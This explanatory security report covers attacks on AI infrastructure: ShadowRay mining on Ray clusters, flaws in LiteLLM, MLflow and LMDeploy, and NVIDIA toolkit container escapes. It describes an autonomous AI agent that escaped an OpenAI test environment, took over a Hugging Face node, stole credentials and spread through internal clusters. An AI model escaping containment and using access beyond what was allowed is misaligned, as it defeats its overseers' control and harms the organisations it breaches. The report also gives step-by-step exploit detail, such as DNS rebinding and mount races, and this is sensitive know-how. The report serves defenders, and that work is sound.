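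The attackers spread through each cluster using Ray's own scheduler, the part that decides which machine runs a task. Ray lets a program list the active machines and assign a task to a particular one. A legitimate program might use this to check the free disk space on every machine. The attackers submitted a job that assigned their installer to each machine in turn, so they didn't have to break into each one separately.

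The next job measured the cluster's processors and graphics cards and reserved about 60% of them for mining. Leaving the rest for the owner's work might delay discovery. The miner ran under names that resembled ordinary system services. The attackers also shut down rival miners and blocked their connections, which suggests that several groups had found the same machines.

To keep their access, the attackers installed a scheduled task that downloaded and ran their latest code every 15 minutes. They also added system services and their own login keys. If an operator only stopped the miner, it would soon have started again, and closing the dashboard would not have removed the attackers from machines they already controlled.

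The attackers stored this code on GitLab, a site for sharing software. GitLab removed their account on 5 November after a report from Oligo, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub removed their new account on 17 November, but they opened another within two hours. Compromised clusters also sent test jobs to other exposed clusters, which could help the attackers find new victims.

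Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers extracted the password for a company's production database from environment variables and settings files. One compromised server also had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Oligo describes the archive as exposed but doesn't show that anyone copied it.

Several of the report's more striking statements are inferences from indirect evidence.

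| What the researchers saw | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| Code with long explanations, needless status messages and a comment that reads like a reply to a request | A language model had written it |
| 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory in use while Ray reported no graphics activity | A hidden miner was using the graphics cards |
| A replacement GitHub account within two hours | The attackers had automated their recovery |
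| An overload attack on a port that mining pools often use | The target may have been a rival pool |
| Signs of activity before November 2025 | The campaign could have begun in September 2024 |

It is plausible that AI wrote the attackers' code, since the odd comment is hard to explain otherwise. But this is an inference from style, and people also write long comments or copy code that contains them. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the code "likely" to be AI-generated in their detailed analysis, but their introduction presents this as established. Whether AI wrote the code makes little difference to the defence, because the attackers entered through the same open interface as in 2023.

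### How many Ray servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Elsewhere in the article, they give the number as over 200,000 and call it a tenfold increase, which would imply about 20,000 at the start. They took the data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots but don't estimate how many.

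Other counts are far lower. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports 315 hosts with an exposed dashboard in March 2024, 77% of which also had a login page. Ray had no login of its own at the time, so those pages presumably belonged to other software on the host or to a proxy protecting the dashboard. Some of the dashboards may therefore not have been open to strangers.

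Hou, Han and colleagues searched for 15 kinds of AI software and found 320,102 services (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). Only 365 were Ray Serve, a part of Ray that answers requests to models. A cluster can run without Ray Serve, so 365 is not a count of Ray dashboards. But the breakdown shows that Hammouchi and Lenzini are wrong to describe ShadowRay as exploitation on the scale of all 320,102 services.

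Another comparison comes from Censys (2026), which counted the addresses that exposed any of 43 AI tools.

| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | March 2024 | Hosts with a Ray dashboard | 315 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Ray Serve services | 365 |
| Censys | October 2025 | Addresses with any of 43 AI tools | About 183,000 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Ray servers | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 |
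| Censys | 2026, nine months after the October count | Addresses with any of 43 AI tools | Over 294,000 |

Oligo's count for Ray alone is higher than Censys' count for 43 tools a month earlier. Censys' preview of its report doesn't list all the tools, so Ray may not be among them, but a gap this large still suggests that the two companies were counting different things.

The counts may differ partly because some are of clusters and others are of machines. A scanner that looks for dashboards can find one address for a cluster of a thousand machines. This might reconcile the figures from March 2024, when Censys found 315 hosts and Oligo reported hundreds of compromised clusters and thousands of servers.

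Honeypots can distort a count much more. A scanner typically identifies software from clues such as a web page's title or a line in the server's reply, and a honeypot can copy these without running the software. InferD, Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot, answers every request from prepared text and never runs a model or an attacker's code. One installation imitates nine self-hosted services, so a simple scan could count it nine times. Ray isn't one of the nine, but the same method would work for it.

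Baines, in *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, measured how much decoy servers inflate the count of servers running Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company. A popular Shodan search returned about 241,000 apparent Confluence servers. Some imitated several unrelated products at once to appear in as many searches as possible. Baines narrowed the search to servers whose replies had more of the features of a real Confluence reply, then removed a large group that all sent the same session identifier, which should be unique. About 4,200 servers remained, or 1.7%.

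If the same share of Oligo's 230,000 servers were real, there would be about 4,000 real servers. That figure only illustrates how large the error could be, because Confluence may attract more decoys than Ray. The real number of exposed Ray servers is probably well below 230,000, but the published counts don't support a more precise estimate. Oligo gave 230,000 as the number of exposed servers, but The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes a campaign in which attackers scanned more than 230,000 servers.

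The evidence that attackers took over real clusters doesn't depend on any of these totals, since Oligo examined job histories and running miners directly.

### An attack through the developer's browser

CVE-2025-62593 let an attacker reach a copy of Ray that was not exposed to the internet. Developers often run Ray on a laptop, where it may listen only on localhost. Other machines can't connect to it then, but the laptop's web browser can, and the browser runs scripts from every site the developer visits.

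Browsers normally restrict such scripts with the same-origin policy, under which a script from one origin (the combination of a site's protocol, name and port) generally can't read replies from another. For example, a script on a weather site can't read the visitor's email in another tab.

DNS rebinding gets around this policy by changing what a name refers to. DNS is the system that translates names such as weather.example into numerical addresses. The attack works as follows:

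1. A developer opens a page on weather.example, which the attacker controls. DNS gives the address of the attacker's server, and the browser loads a page with a script.
2. The attacker changes the DNS entry so that weather.example points to 127.0.0.1, the address of the visitor's own machine.
3. The script makes another request to weather.example. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ray on the laptop.
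4. The protocol, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats Ray as part of the weather site and lets the script submit a job.

A malicious advertisement on an otherwise legitimate site could start the attack without the developer clicking on anything. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) adds that an attacker could also use the browser to reach Ray on other machines in a private company network. This is a problem for Anyscale's 2023 position, because a firewall around the cluster doesn't protect it from a browser that is already behind the firewall.

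Ray's developers had anticipated attacks from web pages and tried to block all job submissions from browsers by checking the User-Agent header, a line in each request that names the program sending it. Common browsers begin this line with "Mozilla", so Ray rejected any request whose header began that way. In a code comment, the developers called the test "very weak" but assumed that a script in a browser could not alter the header.

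That assumption was false because the web standard for requests from scripts allows a page to set its own User-Agent header. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, but a bug in Chrome prevents pages from changing the header, which blocked the attack. A researcher at Oligo thought of changing the header, and JLLeitschuh, then at the security company Socket, combined this with DNS rebinding and demonstrated the attack by using it to open a calculator.

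### The fix and the KEV listing

Version 2.52.0 replaced the test with proper checks on each request's web origin, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026). The same version introduced token authentication, which also stops the attack if the operator turns it on, because a script from another site cannot read or guess the token.

The new protection was incomplete. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271*, Ray still blocked only browser requests that submit data (POST and PUT), not those that delete it (DELETE). In versions up to 2.53.0, a malicious web page could therefore delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, though it could not run code this way. Version 2.54.0 fixed this, so it is a safer minimum than 2.52.0.

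Organisations disagreed about how serious the original flaw was. OSV scores it 9.4, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it "Important" rather than "Critical" because the attack needs both a visit from the developer and DNS rebinding. On 28 November 2025, CISA listed a proof of concept but no exploitation, and judged that an attacker could not automate the attack, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025).

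On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it. By then the fix had been available for almost nine months. Saglam called the listing accurate and advised anyone on an older version to upgrade. CISA has not said who used the flaw or how often, and it lists use in ransomware attacks as "unknown", according to The Next Web.

NVD's entry for CVE-2023-48022, the flaw behind both ShadowRay campaigns, includes no notice of a KEV listing, possibly because CISA requires a clear remedy before it lists a flaw and Anyscale never issued a patch for behaviour it considers intentional. An agency that upgraded to version 2.52.0 could have met the August deadline, but if it left token authentication off, its cluster would still have run jobs for anyone who could reach it.

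## Attacks on LiteLLM, MLflow and LMDeploy in 2026

The attackers who broke into Ray clusters mostly mined cryptocurrency. In 2026, attackers also targeted LiteLLM, MLflow and LMDeploy, three programs that hold valuable credentials or can reach them.

LiteLLM is a model gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the model providers they use. It forwards each request with the company's key for OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. The company can give each team a virtual key, which works only at the gateway. LiteLLM also handles a master key for administrators and the password to its own database.

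MLflow is an experiment tracker that researchers use to record the settings and results of training runs and to store the finished models. LMDeploy is an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. On rented cloud machines, both can often get temporary credentials for stored models and datasets from the cloud provider's metadata service. They may also be able to reach internal databases.

News reports use the word "exploited" for scanning, attempted exploitation and confirmed compromise, which are very different events. Scanning means sending ordinary requests to find out what software a machine runs. Attempted exploitation means sending a request that uses the flaw, whether or not it works. A confirmed compromise requires evidence from a real victim's system, such as an intruder's program running on it.

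### The LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated

The best evidence of a compromise is for LiteLLM. On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion in which attackers ran programs on a LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. They could have got in without a login by combining two flaws.

The first, CVE-2026-42271, is in a function for testing connections to tools. LiteLLM supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools such as calculators or search engines. Some of these tools are programs on the gateway's own machine, so LiteLLM has to start the program to test the connection. A user could name any command instead, and LiteLLM would run it. The function required a login, but in some set-ups an attacker could bypass the login using the second flaw, CVE-2026-48710. This flaw is in Starlette, a Python library for web services, which did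 not properly check the line of a request that names the site.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers came in through the gateway's exposed interface, because the gateway's own process started their programs. It is less definite about the flaws, and calls the intrusion "consistent with" this pair. Once inside, the attackers took these steps:

1. They read the gateway's environment variables, picked out keys and passwords, and sent them to their own server.
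2. They downloaded a program and disguised it as an ordinary Linux service.
3. They checked what rights they had and looked for other intruders' mining software.
4. They adjusted the processor for mining and removed rival miners' scheduled tasks, as the attackers on Ray had done.
5. They used the stolen database password to copy records of models and virtual keys from a database hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud.
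6. They added their own key for SSH, the usual system for logging in to Linux machines remotely, and set their programs to restart if someone stopped them.

Microsoft recorded the commands that collected the keys and sent them out, which is strong evidence of credential theft. The evidence of mining is a little weaker, because Microsoft saw mining components and preparations to run them but doesn't report how long they ran or what they earned.

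Microsoft also investigated an attack on RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search documents. The attackers altered the application to copy each new provider key as someone entered it. They installed no miner, which suggests that the keys alone were worth the effort.

### Repeated fixes and KEV listings

CISA added the first LiteLLM flaw to the KEV catalogue in June, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* gives its CVSS score as 8.7. On 2 September, CISA added seven more flaws, including one each in LiteLLM, Starlette and the workflow program Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The second LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822, let attackers bypass authentication on an MCP function.

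Operators who fixed only the June flaw were still at risk from others. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* describes three flaws that together let anyone with an ordinary account become an administrator and run code on the server. Versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 fixed the June flaw, but version 1.83.14 was the first to fix these three. Torres's *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (2026) reports that in late November VulnCheck listed three more LiteLLM flaws as exploited. CISA's catalogue did not include them.

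Wiz also recorded attacks on honeypots that imitated LiteLLM and MCP servers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft and cryptocurrency mining among them. These attacks show what intruders are trying to do, but not how many real gateways they have taken over.

### How MLflow gave attackers cloud credentials

CVE-2026-64849 is a server-side request forgery flaw in MLflow's webhooks. A webhook is a message that a program sends to a web address when something happens. For example, MLflow can notify a team's chat channel when someone registers a new model. MLflow's function for testing webhooks sends a trial message and shows the user the reply.

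MLflow checked that the address was not an internal one, a protection that its developers had added in version 3.10.0. However, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) explains that it checked only the original address, then followed any redirect. Miggo, a security company, describes the result:

1. The attacker registers a webhook that points to a server they control. The address passes the check.
2. The attacker asks MLflow to test the webhook.
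3. The attacker's server replies with a redirect to an internal address, such as the cloud metadata service.
4. MLflow follows the redirect without checking the new address.
5. MLflow returns the internal service's reply to the attacker.

On a cloud machine, that reply can contain temporary credentials. The attacker could also use DNS rebinding, as in the browser attack on Ray, because MLflow looked up the hostname again after checking it. MLflow 3.15.0 fixes both problems by checking the address of every connection just after it opens.

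The official record at first described the attack as needing no login in any version before 3.15.0. Rapid7 (2026) publishes a narrower description, which lists only versions from 3.3.0 and says the attacker needs valid credentials if the operator has turned on MLflow's authentication. But by default, these functions are open to anyone who can reach the server, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

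The CVE record appeared on 17 August 2026, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited two days later. The security company watchTowr told SecurityWeek that attacks began within hours of "CVE assignment". It presumably meant the record's publication, because GitHub had reserved the number on 20 July. watchTowr also warned that attackers were stealing cloud credentials and secrets. If so, some organisations were compromised, but the warning includes no victim count or details of a particular case, so it is weaker evidence than Microsoft's investigation.

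### A path traversal flaw that ran code directly

An earlier MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-2033, gave an attacker more control. MLflow stores files from training runs, such as models and charts, as "artifacts". According to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the server did not properly check artifact paths before using them. This let an attacker without a login run code under MLflow's service account. A researcher reported the flaw in July 2025, and Zero Day Initiative published the advisory on 13 February 2026.

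GCVE (2026) reproduces CISA's assessment of this flaw, which is almost the reverse of its assessment of the webhook flaw.

| | Webhook flaw | Artifact flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | Server-side request forgery | Path traversal |
| What the attacker gains directly | Replies from internal addresses | Code running on the server |
| Control, according to CISA | Partial | Total |
| Exploitation, according to CISA | Active | None |
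| Can an attacker automate it? | Yes | No |
| Date of CISA's assessment | 20 August 2026 | 25 February 2026 |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 8.1 |

The flaw that only fetches data has the higher score. One reason is that its damage crosses into a separately controlled system, the metadata service, which selects a different version of the CVSS formula. The losses of confidentiality (high, 0.56) and integrity (low, 0.22) combine to

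*D* = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.657

The damage then contributes 7.52 × (*D* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*D* − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72, and the ease of the attack still contributes 3.89. The formula multiplies their sum by 1.08, which gives 9.3. Without the crossing, the score would be 8.2.

The artifact flaw would have scored 9.8 if the Zero Day Initiative had judged the attack's complexity to be low. Red Hat did judge it low but expected less damage, so it scored the flaw 7.3. The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence, since CISA made its assessment only five days after the record appeared.

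### From disclosure to attack on LMDeploy

Users can ask LMDeploy questions about an image by giving its web address. Before version 0.12.3, the server fetched any address it received, including internal ones. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit this flaw came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication, though the figure depends on which publication the time is measured from.

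| Event in April 2026 | Time (UTC) | Time until the first observed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| NVD creates the CVE entry | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory appears in GitHub's main database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| First attempt on Sysdig's honeypot | 22 April, 03:35 | |

Sysdig, which sells security products, chose the third event because people can't easily search for advisories in individual repositories. The choice is reasonable, but an attacker who watched LMDeploy's repository would have had more than three days. Sysdig set up its LMDeploy honeypot only after the third event, so it could not have recorded earlier attacks. The flaw was therefore under attack within 12 and a half hours of wide publication, and possibly sooner.

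The visitor sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to make the server fetch credentials from the metadata service, then contact a database on the same machine and a site that records incoming connections. They read the server's list of functions, tried one that disconnects machines in a cluster, then checked which other services were running locally. Some of this was scanning, but it also counts as attempted exploitation because the scan used the flaw itself.

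The Hacker News (2026) described the flaw as under "active exploitation in the wild", although the evidence it reported came from this honeypot. Sysdig does not identify a real victim and says the flaw was not in the KEV catalogue at the time.

The LMDeploy flaw lets an attacker send simple requests from inside the victim's network, but it doesn't let them run code. Even stealing credentials may be harder than with MLflow, which returned the internal reply in full. LMDeploy expected an image, and Sysdig does not show how the text of a credential would get back to the attacker. Amazon's newer metadata service also requires a session token, and an attacker can't use this flaw to send the type of request needed to get one.

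Sysdig argues that generative AI is helping attackers exploit flaws sooner, because they can use a detailed advisory as a prompt for writing an exploit. The advisory named the faulty file and the missing check, and no public exploit existed. But a skilled person could also have written an exploit from that description, and there is no evidence in the ten requests of whether the attacker used AI.

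### What an attacker can do with stolen credentials

A stolen credential gives an attacker the rights of its owner, which may or may not include running programs on a computer.

| Credential | What it gives | Control of a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | Use of models at the owner's expense | No |
| Database password | Stored records, possibly including more keys | Not usually |
| LiteLLM virtual key | Use of the gateway | Only with a further flaw |
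| Temporary cloud credentials | Whatever the machine's cloud role permits | Only if the role can start or change machines |
| SSH key | Login to a machine | Yes, within the account's rights |
| Right to publish a software package | Code on the machines of people who install it | Yes |

In Microsoft's case, the attackers already controlled the gateway when they used the database password to get data. In a laboratory test, the security company Miggo instead started by reading data from the database and used it to run code in LiteLLM's container. Miggo exploited CVE-2026-42208, a flaw that let anyone insert instructions into LiteLLM's database queries, to read virtual keys without logging in. The keys gave it access to functions that require a login, and it could run code only because one of those functions could run commands. Getting from the container to the host would have required another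 weakness.

An attack on LiteLLM in October spread to other people's computers. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM's staff accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May, then removed the file but did not revoke the key. An attacker used the key to gain access to LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, and on 21 October the company's release system published a version containing malware, as Wang (2026) confirms in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

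The malicious version stayed on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though automated systems may have made many of them. The malware ran on users' machines and collected their credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

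### The count of 36,769 exposed endpoints

In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, counted 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests) on the public internet. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before the server answers a web request (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

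Strangers could not necessarily use the other 98%. A program can show its login page to anyone but require a password for everything else, or require a key only for particular functions. Honeypots may also inflate the total, as they probably did for Ray. Even an endpoint that responds to strangers may not have a flaw that lets them run code.

Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, of which 294 (9.6%) accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Anyone who tried that key could have obtained the provider keys on those gateways, and in Wiz's tests this kind of access also led to cloud accounts. The other gateways refused the key, although some may have had other weaknesses. Getting into the 294 required no software flaw, so updates would not have protected them unless their operators also changed the key.

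## From a container to the host: NVIDIA Container Toolkit and shared AI services

Miggo ran code inside LiteLLM's container but still needed another weakness to reach the host, a step called a container escape. Several flaws in NVIDIA's software have made such escapes possible on machines with GPUs. These flaws are most dangerous for companies that run many customers' models on the same machines, because an attacker can sign up as a customer.

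### What a container allows and what it blocks

An attacker who takes over a process in a container gets that process's rights, and may be root there. Linux limits what the attacker can do in three main ways. Namespaces give the container its own file tree, its own list of processes and usually its own network. Control groups cap the memory and processor time it can use. Capabilities divide root's powers into separate permissions, such as permission to change network settings, and an operator can withhold any of them. Root in a container can therefore usually change every file inside it, but can't see the host's other files and processes.

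These barriers also hide the GPU. To use it, a program needs device files that belong to the host and driver libraries that match the host's driver. The people who build a container image, the package of files and settings from which a container starts, can't know which driver each host will have. Another program has to add the missing pieces from the host, and for NVIDIA's GPUs this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Wiz describes the process:

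1. An operator asks Docker, a common program for running containers, to start an image with GPU access.
2. The toolkit adds a hook, a program that runs at a set point during start-up.
3. The software that creates the container prepares its file tree, then runs the hook on the host.
4. The hook mounts the device files and libraries in the container, which makes them appear there without copying them.
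5. The same software applies the remaining restrictions and starts the container's own program.

The hook runs with the host's privileges, but it works in a file tree whose contents the image's author chose. It also runs before some of the container's restrictions take effect. A mistake in the hook can therefore give the image's author access to the host before the container has finished starting.

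### A path that changed after the check

The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was in a compatibility feature for programs that need different versions of the CUDA libraries from those on the host. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for computing on GPUs. An image could supply its own versions of the libraries in a particular folder, and the toolkit mounted them where programs would look for them.

Before mounting anything, the toolkit checked that every path in the folder led to a place inside the container. Wiz found that the first mount could change where the second path led. Suppose the folder contains two entries called "first" and "second":

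1. The toolkit checks both. "second" is an ordinary file, so it passes.
2. The toolkit mounts "first". The attacker has built the image so that this mount replaces the folder's contents.
3. "second" is now a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location, and it leads out of the container.
4. The toolkit mounts "second" without repeating the check, and the host's files appear in the container.

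Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Attackers often have to time the change precisely so that it falls between the check and the use, but here the toolkit's first mount made the change.

The host's files were mounted read-only, so an attacker could have read them to steal credentials but could not have changed them. To take full control, Wiz's researchers connected to the Unix socket through which Docker accepts commands and started a new container with full rights over the host. A Unix socket is a connection point in the file tree that programs on the same machine use to exchange messages, and a read-only mount does not block connections to it.

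INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 as vulnerable in their default configuration. Hosts that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer standard for giving containers access to devices, did not run the faulty code. The attack worked only if someone ran a crafted image, so Wiz advised operators to prioritize hosts that might run untrusted images.

### The bypass of the first fix

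NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 in September 2024, but the fix was incomplete. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025) explains that it restricted mounts whose source was a symbolic link, but an attacker could get around this with a shared volume and a race condition. A shared volume is a folder that several containers can use, so one container could presumably change a path while the toolkit was setting up another. Yupeng credits the discovery to Lei Wang of Huawei. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reports that the September update left systems open to attack.

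INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) dates the public record to 12 February 2025. For more than four months before then, operators who had installed the first fix could have believed they were safe. Wiz withheld the technical details during that time because NVIDIA's security team knew the patch was incomplete.

Version 1.17.4 fixed both flaws. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359*, NVIDIA describes a setting that restores the use of libraries from the container for programs that depend on it. The safe configuration leaves that setting off.

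### A setting from the container image

The third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in a newer hook for the same compatibility feature. An image can set environment variables for its own programs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this type of hook also received them unless its developers prevented it, and NVIDIA's had not.

One standard Linux variable makes a program load an additional library before doing anything else. The hook ran with the container's file tree as its current folder, so the variable could point to a library inside the image. The hook loaded the attacker's library with root rights on the host. In Wiz's demonstration, the library only created a file on the host recording which user it was running as. The attack did not rely on memory corruption, guessing or timing.

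The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and 1.17.8 fixed it. Operators who couldn't update could turn the hook off. Before version 1.17.5, only hosts in CDI mode were vulnerable. Yupeng had recommended that mode for avoiding the second flaw, so an operator who switched to it without updating would still have been vulnerable to this one.

GCVE lists the metric values behind the flaw's CVSS score of 9.0. They match those for vLLM's CVE-2025-30165, which scored 8.0, except that the damage crosses from the container to the host. This raises the score, as it did for MLflow's webhook flaw.

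The host doesn't need to be reachable from the internet. An attacker could publish a tempting image, tamper with a company's image store or become a customer of a service that runs images. An operator who patches publicly reachable machines first might therefore fix this flaw last.

Wiz, which sells cloud security products, estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. The share in real danger was probably much smaller, because a vulnerable toolkit is dangerous only if someone runs an attacker's image with it.

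### Later flaws in the toolkit

The same kinds of mistake have continued. In July 2025, *CVE-2025-23267* (liyajie, 2025) described how another of the toolkit's hooks could follow a link in a crafted image. A year later, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, a third time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

| Flaw | Mistake | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed version | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Path changed after the check | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | 8.3 |
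| CVE-2025-23359 | Path changed through a shared volume | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Hook accepted the image's variables | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 9.0 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Condition changed after the check | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | 8.5 |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms the fixed version and lists no workaround. Many Kubernetes clusters get the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs it on each GPU machine. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) includes the Operator as affected up to version 26.3.1, so administrators of those clusters have to update the Operator too.

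OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists no exploitation of the latest flaw, but that assessment was made on the day of publication. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reports, without technical details, that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 also escaped containers through the toolkit.

### The Hugging Face test

Hugging Face and Replicate both run customers' models on their own machines. Models can contain code, so running strangers' code is part of the service. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by Replicate engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, says this is a big part of the company's business. So when Wiz tested the two services, the failure was in the isolation that should keep customers separate from one another, not in Wiz's ability to run code.

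In April 2024, Wiz described how its researchers had copied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and altered its pickle file so that loading it would run their code. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face as a private model and requested a prediction. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format.

The code ran in a pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes manages together, on Amazon's cloud. From there, the researchers could reach the metadata service of the node, the machine running the pod, which gave them the node's identity. They exchanged that identity for access to the cluster's control interface, where they could list other pods and read secrets that would have helped them move through the cluster. Wiz calls this a container escape, but in the steps it describes, the researchers exploited permissive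 cloud settings rather than a bug in the container software.

An Trinh and Duc Nguyen had published this route a year earlier in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (2023). Like Wiz, they recommend limiting how many network hops the metadata service's replies can travel. A pod is one hop further away than its node, so a limit of one keeps the replies from reaching it. But some software in pods legitimately needs the metadata service and would stop working.

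Wiz found a second problem in Spaces, where customers host small applications. The running applications were well isolated, but code that ran while Hugging Face was building an application could reach an internal store of container images. The store held several customers' images, and Wiz could have read or replaced any of them.

Hugging Face acknowledged shortcomings in its isolated environments and said it had fixed all the issues. It also more strictly separated the areas that run models, but continued to allow pickle. Neither company reported any theft of customer data, and Wiz told customers in *Crying Out Cloud* (2024) that they did not need to do anything.

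### Two routes to Replicate's queue

Replicate's customers upload whole containers, so Wiz could run code there by uploading its own. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the researchers were root in the container but could not easily escape to the node. The container did not have the extra rights of a privileged container, and it had no account for Kubernetes' control interface.

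However, Wiz's container shared a network namespace with a second container, which ran a trusted program called director. Director passed customers' requests to the model and was logged in to a central queue in Redis, a fast in-memory database. The connection was unencrypted, and Wiz's container had capabilities that let it read and insert network traffic. The researchers didn't know the queue's password, but they could insert commands into the connection that director had already opened.

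The queue held requests from many customers. To avoid touching anyone else's data, the researchers altered a request from another account they owned. They received its prompt and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to other customers' requests.

Replicate's engineers knew the internal traffic needed encryption, but thought the network isolation gave them time to add it. They had overlooked the shared namespace. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after speaking with Wiz, they removed the two network capabilities from all model containers. Since 20 February, they have also encrypted all internal traffic from the pods. Wiz states that "No customer data was compromised", and nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone else knew of the flaw.

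Wiz later reached the same queue another way. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe using CVE-2024-0132 to escape from a container at Replicate to its node, where they found the queue's password. Encrypting the connection therefore could not have kept them out. At DigitalOcean, another cloud company, they used the same flaw to get a node's Kubernetes credentials, which gave access to a cluster of more than 700 nodes and to customers' secrets. The researchers worked with both companies and NVIDIA to fix the problems.

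### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A real attack later used the route through the metadata service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, took control of the node, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

In an August 2026 update, Trinh and Nguyen write that the agent had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and followed "this exact path". It used the node's identity to create a privileged pod with access to the host's files. Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had fixed the problem, so that fix probably didn't cover the machines that process datasets.

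This time, Hugging Face found that the intruder had gained unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 16 July, it was still checking whether this included any customer or partner data. It found no tampering with public models. It rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the stolen credentials.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

After its work on the toolkit, Wiz concluded that containers should never be the only barrier between customers. The choice of additional barrier determines what an attacker who escapes a container has to break next.

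| What separates customers | What they still share | What an attacker with root inside must break next |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | The host's kernel, GPU driver and set-up programs | Any of these, or an overly permissive setting |
| Virtual machines | The physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that divides it | The hypervisor, or a device or folder it shares with the virtual machine |
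| Separate hardware | Networks, accounts and management systems | Another machine, through the network or with stolen credentials |

gVisor, a system from Google, is an intermediate option. It puts a layer of its own between a container and the host's kernel, which makes kernel bugs harder to reach. But Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 affected gVisor too, since the toolkit did its mounting from the host. The later step through Docker's socket needed changes on some systems.

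A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a bug in that kernel doesn't by itself give an attacker access to the host, but the hypervisor can still have flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a hypervisor flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in a live service run by Vercel, a web hosting company. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

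Shared folders can also weaken isolation. Docker Sandboxes isolate AI agents from the computers they run on, but Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) describes two flaws that let a malicious guest use symbolic links to get out of its shared folder. Docker fixed them in version 0.42.0. As with NVIDIA's toolkit, the flaws were in a program on the host that handled paths an attacker could change.

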